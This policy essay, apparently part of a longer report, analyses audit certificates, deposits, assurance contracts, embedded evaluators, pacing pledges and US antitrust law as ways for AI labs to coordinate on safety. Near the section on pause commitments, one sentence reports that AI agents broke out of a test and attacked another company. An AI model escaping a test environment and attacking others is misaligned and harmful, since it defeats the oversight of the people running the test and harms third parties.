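A certificate turns an audit into a yes-or-no result that can trigger a payment or a penalty. In *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen summarises work with Trager and Emery-Xu that compares three schemes. The first subsidises only safety research. In the second, an auditor checks firms' spending plans and certifies the firms that will reach a minimum level of safety, and certified firms get a subsidy on all their spending. The third uses the same certificate but penalises firms that fail to earn it.

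The research subsidy and both certification schemes promote safety better than cheap compute that firms can use as they like. Jensen finds that either certification scheme can be much more effective than the research subsidy, in both safety and cost. To qualify, a firm must be safe enough after it receives the subsidy, so it can't qualify on its past record and then cut back on safety. But the auditor in this model checks plans, which a real firm could abandon once certified, so a real scheme would need a second check later.

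With the error rates used earlier (25 and 5 percent), the subsidy and the penalty would each have to exceed 100 in the two-firm example. The subsidy would cost a government about 190, while the penalty would cost it only the audits.

Jensen argues that firms might still welcome the penalty because it also binds their rivals. Each would earn about 35 after expected wrongful fines, compared with 25 in the unregulated race. But if auditors wrongly fined safe firms 15 percent of the time, each would earn only about 10, and both would have good reason to oppose the scheme.

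### Audit arrangements in late 2026

Three arrangements that took shape in 2026 could eventually supply the findings that payments need.

| Arrangement | What it measures | Who pays | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois annual audits | Compliance with the state's law, including the developer's own safety framework, and internal controls | The developer | The developer publishes the report with redactions, and the attorney general can sue |
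| California's auditor registry | Controls that a company needs to comply with state law | The company that commissions the audit | The report lists remedies, and courts may take the audit into account |
| Embedded evaluators | Whether a company follows its safety rules, what incidents occur and how its models behave | Not specified in the proposal | The evaluators report it, with no set penalty |

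The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires audits a year later (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. In late November, Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027* still listed it among the laws due to start in January. At the federal level, the White House Accord asks its signatories to use outside auditors voluntarily, CBS News reported that month in *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

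The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the rules, but a developer can follow them and still have unsafe models. Much of what the auditor checks comes from a framework the developer wrote. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (May 2026) listed failure to follow that framework among the grounds for a penalty, which gives a developer a reason to promise less in it. A designer who tied a large payment to the audit would need to hold the framework to an outside standard.

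The penalties are also small, like California's. Levi and colleagues put the maximum at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Publicity or a contract open only to firms with a clean audit might influence firms more than the fine. But if being safe raised a firm's chance of a clean audit by 20 percentage points, the contract would have to bring in more than $1 billion in profit to outweigh a $200 million gain from skipping a test.

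Illinois protects its auditors from some kinds of pressure. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. But the developer still chooses whom to hire, so a strict auditor can lose its client. The flat fee also doesn't reward the auditor for working harder.

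The state could also pay auditors a vigilant incentive, which it would reclaim if they missed a serious violation. Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so legislators could fund the incentive the same way. The Act's whistleblower protections would help the state find violations that auditors missed.

California has started by regulating AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026, neither of which requires a company to have an audit. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, only registered auditors may check compliance with the state's AI laws from 2029. They can't review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the same matters at the audited company within the past 12 months. An executive order moved the registry's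 opening up to 2027, but Mondaq gives two dates for it, 1 May and 1 December.

Auditors can also apply for a government credential. If someone sues a company over harm caused by its AI, having had an audit under this scheme is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The audit could work like a payment by lowering the damages the company expects to pay. But if a lenient auditor's report carried as much weight in court as a strict one's, companies would have no reason to choose the strict auditor.

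California can remove an auditor from the registry for breaking its rules. From 2029, removal would end the auditor's business in this field in the state, so the threat resembles a vigilant incentive. But it would encourage thorough work only if the state treated a careless audit as a violation. The executive order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether to place credentialed auditors inside frontier labs, and whether developers should report every loss of control over a model.

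Amodei proposed a private version of this in September. According to Holland & Knight, organisations such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would get lasting access to a company's systems and training, much like employees, and would report incidents as they happened. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals. Evaluators present all year could catch shortcuts that an annual audit would miss. They would also make it harder for a company to hide new capabilities from rivals, which helps sustain restraint.

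Amodei compares these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority, while embedded evaluators are there because the company agreed to let them in. If the company could end the arrangement after a bad report, the evaluators would face the same pressure as any auditor that depends on its client. A government or funder could counter this pressure by paying the evaluators itself and making its payments to the company depend on continued access.

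## Agreements the firms make themselves, and antitrust law

In the reference example, each firm would earn 40 if both were safe and 25 if both cut corners, so the two would gain 30 in total by agreeing to be safe. They can do this without government money, but they need a way to make their promises binding, and in the United States the agreement must also comply with antitrust law.

### Deposits

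Each firm could give a deposit to an escrow agent (a neutral party that holds money for others) and forfeit it if an auditor finds that the firm cut corners. Losing a deposit costs a firm as much as paying a fine of the same size, so a deposit slightly above 20 makes safety dominant in the two-firm example. In the earlier case of a three-month test, a firm gains at most $200 million by skipping the test, so a deposit slightly above $200 million would be enough. A firm that stays safe gets its deposit back and loses only what it could have earned by investing the money elsewhere. If auditors catch 25 percent of firms that cut corners and falsely accuse 5 percent of safe firms, as in the previous section, the deposit in the two-firm example would have to exceed 100.

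Getting either firm to post a deposit is harder. If A posts 21 and B doesn't, A will be safe and B will cut corners, so A earns 5 and B earns 52. If neither posts, each earns 25. Posting a deposit therefore has the same payoffs as being safe in the original table, and refusing is each firm's dominant strategy. The firms now face the same prisoner's dilemma when they decide whether to sign the agreement.

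### Contracts that wait for rivals

The firms can avoid this with a contract of the kind Segal analysed, under which neither firm is bound by its deposit until both have signed. The table shows what A earns from signing and from refusing.

| Contract | If B signs | If B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit of 21 that binds at once | Sign 40, refuse 52 | Sign 5, refuse 25 |
| Deposit that binds only if both sign | Sign 40, refuse 25 | Sign 25, refuse 25 |
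| The same, plus 1 for a firm that signs alone | Sign 40, refuse 25 | Sign 26, refuse 25 |

Economists call the contract in the second row an assurance contract. Crowdfunding sites use the same idea when they charge backers only if a project reaches its target.

In the second row, if A expects B to refuse, A earns 25 whether or not it signs, so it has no reason to sign. Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The Private Provision of Public Goods via Dominant Assurance Contracts*, proposed the remedy in the third row. A promoter promises a small payment to anyone who signs if too few others do. Signing is then the better choice whatever the other firm does, so both firms sign and the promoter pays nothing. A foundation with very little money could be the promoter for firms worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the payment would have to compensate a firm for its legal fees and the embarrassment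 of a failed deal.

With more than two firms, the contract has to specify how many must sign before it takes effect. Suppose there are five firms, and each gains 12 by cutting corners when the other four are safe. If four signatures are enough, every firm would like to be the one that stays out and gains the 12. If all five must sign, no firm can do this, because if any firm refuses, they all return to the unsafe race. But then one firm that doubts the danger, or hopes to win a concession, can block the other four. A lab in another country could do the same without joining the talks.

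### Offering to pay a rival

Hal Varian's *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed* (1994) proposes a different approach called the compensation mechanism. In the version for a prisoner's dilemma, each firm first makes a binding offer to pay the other for being safe. Both firms see the offers and then decide whether to be safe.

If each firm in the example offers to pay the other 21 for being safe, the payoffs are the same as under the earlier fine of 21 that an unsafe firm pays to a safe rival, but no authority has to impose the payments. Safety is therefore dominant for both firms. If both are safe, the payments cancel. If only one is safe, it earns 26 and the other earns 31.

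Each firm has a reason to make these offers. With no offers, each earns 25. If A offers B 21, B becomes safe and earns 26. A still cuts corners, because B has offered it nothing, and earns 31, which is 6 more than before. If B then offers A 13, A becomes safe too, and B's earnings rise from 26 to 40 + 21 − 13 = 48.

A firm also would not withdraw its offer while the other's stands. If B offers 21 and A offers nothing, A is safe, B cuts corners, and A earns 26 instead of 40. But A would gain by lowering its offer. B's offer of 21 ensures that A will be safe, and A knows that B expects this, so A needs to cover only the 12 that B would gain by cutting corners against a safe rival. An offer of 13 is enough, and A then earns 48.

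B can reason in the same way, and if both firms offer only 13, they are in a coordination game that can end with both earning 40 or both earning 25. A firm that fears the worse outcome can raise its offer back to 21 and be sure of 32. Two calculating firms would therefore not settle on both offering 21 and having the payments cancel. In theory, they should still end up safe, but each would prefer the other to make the larger offer.

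The title of Varian's paper states the main condition, that the participants are well informed. To choose the right offer, A has to know how much B gains from cutting corners, and B profits if A overestimates that gain. If an offer of 13 would be enough but B persuades A that it needs 21, B keeps the extra 8.

### What happened in the laboratory

Andreoni and Varian (1999) tested the mechanism in *Preplay Contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*. Paid participants first played an ordinary prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, then played it with an opening stage in which each player could make a binding offer to pay the other for cooperating. Players cooperated in roughly a quarter of their choices without the offer stage and about half with it.

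The theory predicts that nearly everyone will cooperate once offers are possible, but the mechanism closed only about a third of the gap to that level. Andreoni and Varian attribute this to players' tastes for cooperation and for equal outcomes, which interacted with the payments. Resentment could undermine an offer of 13 between firms, as it could the unequal offers in the third section. Someone who would have cooperated out of goodwill may also feel less obliged to once payment is offered.

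*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2007) reports a later experiment that is closer to the example here. In its games, the offers that theory predicts leave two equilibria, as offers of 13 do. Mutual cooperation was again much more common with payments than without them, and most common when the two players' offers were identical and large enough. This suggests that firms using the mechanism should settle on equal offers and not haggle over who pays more.

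Both experiments told players the exact payoffs and enforced every offer, and AI firms would have neither advantage. The firms would also face a legal problem, because antitrust authorities already prosecute payments from one competitor to another for going slower. In *FTC v. Actavis* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug maker's payment to keep a rival's generic version off the market could violate antitrust law.

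### The pacing pledges of September 2026

Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, proposed three steps. The first was embedded evaluators. The second, as Holland & Knight describe it, was for companies in democratic countries to agree on checkpoints. For instance, a model that could break into software at a certain success rate would have to pass specified safety tests before anyone developed it further. The companies might also limit the computing power in a training run, or the use of AI to improve AI. The third step was to extend coordination to non-democratic governments, with inspections.

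Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed variations of the proposal within hours, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026). Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, ANI reported that month.

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court.

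Applying the test from the third section means asking what a firm would lose by breaking each promise.

| Promise | What a firm loses by breaking it | Effect on the gain from cutting corners |
|---|---|---|
| Admit embedded evaluators | Reputation | Small at first, but rivals learn sooner if a firm speeds up |
| Agree on checkpoints and compute limits | Whatever penalty the firms write into the agreement | Could remove it, but no such agreement exists |
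| White House Accord | Reputation and the administration's goodwill | Small, unless customers or officials act on a breach |

A damaged reputation can act as a penalty. If breaking a public pledge lowered a firm's payoff by 15 through lost customers and departing researchers, it would leave the firms in the example in a coordination game, just as a fine of 15 does. Nobody has measured how much breaking a safety pledge hurts an AI company, and customers may forgive a firm that wins the race.

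The evaluator pledges look more useful than the accord, mainly because they could give rivals the early warning that sustains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Evaluators would help much less if they reported only to the board of the company they evaluate.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when the company will hold a model back, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

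The old pledge bound Anthropic whatever its rivals did. In the example, it committed one firm to earning 5 instead of 25 if the other cut corners, with no penalty for backing out except damage to its reputation. A firm tends to keep such a promise only until it becomes expensive. The usual defence of the change is that a pause by one lab achieves little while others race. Gan's simulation gives this some support, since one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a limit on all three would.

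The new condition depends on how far ahead Anthropic is, not on whether its rivals are also willing to pause. If every lab adopted the same rule, at most one could have a significant lead at any time, and in a close race none would. They could all follow the rule without any of them ever pausing. Under an assurance contract, each firm pauses if the others do, so a close race doesn't prevent a pause.

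Some firms have nevertheless slowed down alone. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI each called for tighter rules and pointed to their own recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that fell short of their safety standards. These pauses show that cutting corners isn't always a lab's best choice. But they came after a summer in which AI agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, when a further incident could have seriously harmed the firm responsible, so they are weaker evidence of what a lab would do after a year without such incidents.

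### Why an agreement to slow down can look like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal *per se*, without examining their motives or effects. They judge most others under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm.

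Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as a limit on output, since the firms would be agreeing to produce better models more slowly. If the court decided that the agreement had no purpose other than limiting output, a safety justification would probably not save it. A promise to slow down together is much riskier legally than a joint safety research programme in which each firm sets its own timetable.

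The reference example shows why judges are wary of these agreements. When all the firms invest in safety, each firm's profit rises from 25 to 40, but a successful cartel also raises its members' profits. A court looking only at the firms' accounts couldn't tell whether the extra 15 came from avoiding accidents or from not competing. It would also have to consider the effects on everyone else, which are hard to prove when the benefit is a disaster that didn't occur.

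In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument. A professional body had defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead engineers to do cheap, dangerous work. The Court held that the Sherman Act doesn't allow competitors to justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. In most of the models in the earlier sections, competition similarly makes AI less safe.

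On 18 September, within a week of Amodei's essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Musk's AI company) and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of paying users nationwide. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that the executives' public endorsements formed an agreement that makes subscriptions less valuable. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several labs described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*), but they don't object to any company slowing down by itself.

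The suit faces at least two obstacles. Executives who praise the same essay on the same day haven't necessarily agreed to anything, and under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) plaintiffs must offer facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar conduct. Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, in this case that they would otherwise have had better AI models. In a case about search engines, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims against Google because they had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have existed, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). That November update mentions no ruling in the pacing case.

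Even a weak suit can deter firms, because successful antitrust plaintiffs can collect three times their losses. The law also undermines the devices described above, because American courts generally won't enforce a contract whose performance would itself violate antitrust law. A firm that cut corners on safety might therefore get its deposit back by arguing that the agreement was a cartel.

### What the law already allows

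A company can slow down by itself without antitrust risk. It can also watch its rivals and respond to what they do, since the Sherman Act applies to agreements and not to independent decisions. But publicly offering to slow down if others do is riskier, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated an invitation to collude as unlawful even when nobody accepted it.

Firms may also jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all. Under a doctrine that dates from *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), joint lobbying doesn't violate the Sherman Act even if the resulting law restricts competition. A government rule would also bind firms that refused to sign a private agreement.

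For cooperation that stops short of pacing, the existing protections are partial:

- **Joint research:** The National Cooperative Research and Production Act guarantees the rule of reason for joint research ventures and limits damages for those that notify the government. It generally doesn't protect an agreement to restrict a member's other research, so it would cover a shared safety laboratory but not a shared speed limit.
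- **Threat information:** The FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) stated in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyberattacks was unlikely to raise concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* finds this a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but notes that it doesn't settle whether firms may coordinate release dates, capabilities or the pace of development.
- **Advance opinions:** A firm can ask the DOJ for a business review letter, or the FTC for an advisory opinion, on a specific plan. A favourable answer indicates that the agency doesn't intend to sue, but it doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

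In December 2024, the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they began asking for comments on a replacement. Attorneys general from 11 states and the District of Columbia responded by opposing exceptions for particular industries, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

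### What officials and legislators propose

Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, speaking for himself, said that requests for regulation and an exemption at the same time made him very suspicious, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the companies wanted barriers to new competitors.

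The DOJ was more open. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said in mid-September that the administration was considering whether to update the 2014 guidance to cover AI. He offered to meet any frontier lab that had a concern but said none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to Koenig (2026), *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

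On 23 July, before Amodei wrote his essay, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill in the Senate, with a companion bill in the House. The announcement from Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents it mainly as a defence against foreign distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by questioning it systematically. But the text of the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) goes much further than protecting the exchange of information. It would also exempt agreements to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI from antitrust law.

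To qualify, an agreement must have reducing a listed security risk as its exclusive purpose, and at most an insubstantial part of it may serve any other aim. The list includes help with biological or cyber weapons, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that escapes human oversight or improves itself in ways that make these dangers substantially more likely. The firms must first send the DOJ a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction. If someone sues, the firms have to prove that they acted in good faith and only to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could still ask a court to block an agreement that was reasonably likely to increase security risks overall, for example by letting a less careful foreign lab take the lead.

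Those conditions have some weaknesses. The firms must notify the DOJ but don't need its approval, and the notice stays secret, so a smaller competitor or a customer couldn't learn what the firms had told the government. The "exclusive purpose" test may also be too strict for the firms to rely on, because any slowdown saves them money and a plaintiff would argue that the saving was a substantial part of the aim, so a cautious lawyer might still advise against signing.

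The bill also only permits agreements and sets no penalty for breaking one. But making an agreement lawful would give the firms a much better chance of enforcing a deposit in court. The bill would do nothing about firms that stayed out, and an American exemption wouldn't protect anyone from the European Union's cartel rules.

According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defence bill. No exemption appears to have become law by the start of December 2026.

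### For and against an exemption

Supporters argue that uncertainty alone stops useful cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often say in private that their companies' lawyers block it. Guidance would reassure those lawyers about enforcement by the agencies, but only Congress can remove the risk of a class action for triple damages. September's lawsuit shows that fear of such a suit is reasonable.

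Opponents reply that firms don't need an exemption for legitimate safety work. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for weeks and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the DOJ's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine collaboration on safety and security. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objects to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver.

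In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust specialists about exempting such agreements for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One contributor pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another preferred guidance because agencies can revise it as the technology changes, whereas a statute may become obsolete. The Chamber invited the experts and published only selected answers, so the answers may not represent the profession.

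Part of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of cooperation as one. Lehane and Kanter are persuasive about sharing test results, incident reports and vulnerabilities, for which an updated version of the 2014 statement would probably be enough. Their argument doesn't settle the question of binding agreements on speed, which would change the firms' payoffs most. Guidance would give such an agreement little protection, because the most likely challengers are private plaintiffs and a firm trying to recover its deposit.

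If a government wants binding limits on how fast firms develop AI, it has to either exempt a private agreement from antitrust law or impose the limits itself. An exemption is quicker to use and draws on what the firms know, but it lets them choose the terms and doesn't bind firms outside the agreement. If Congress chose an exemption, it could reduce the danger of a cartel by requiring the DOJ's approval, publishing the terms, and ending each agreement after a fixed period unless independent evaluators found that the firms had used the time to make their models safer.
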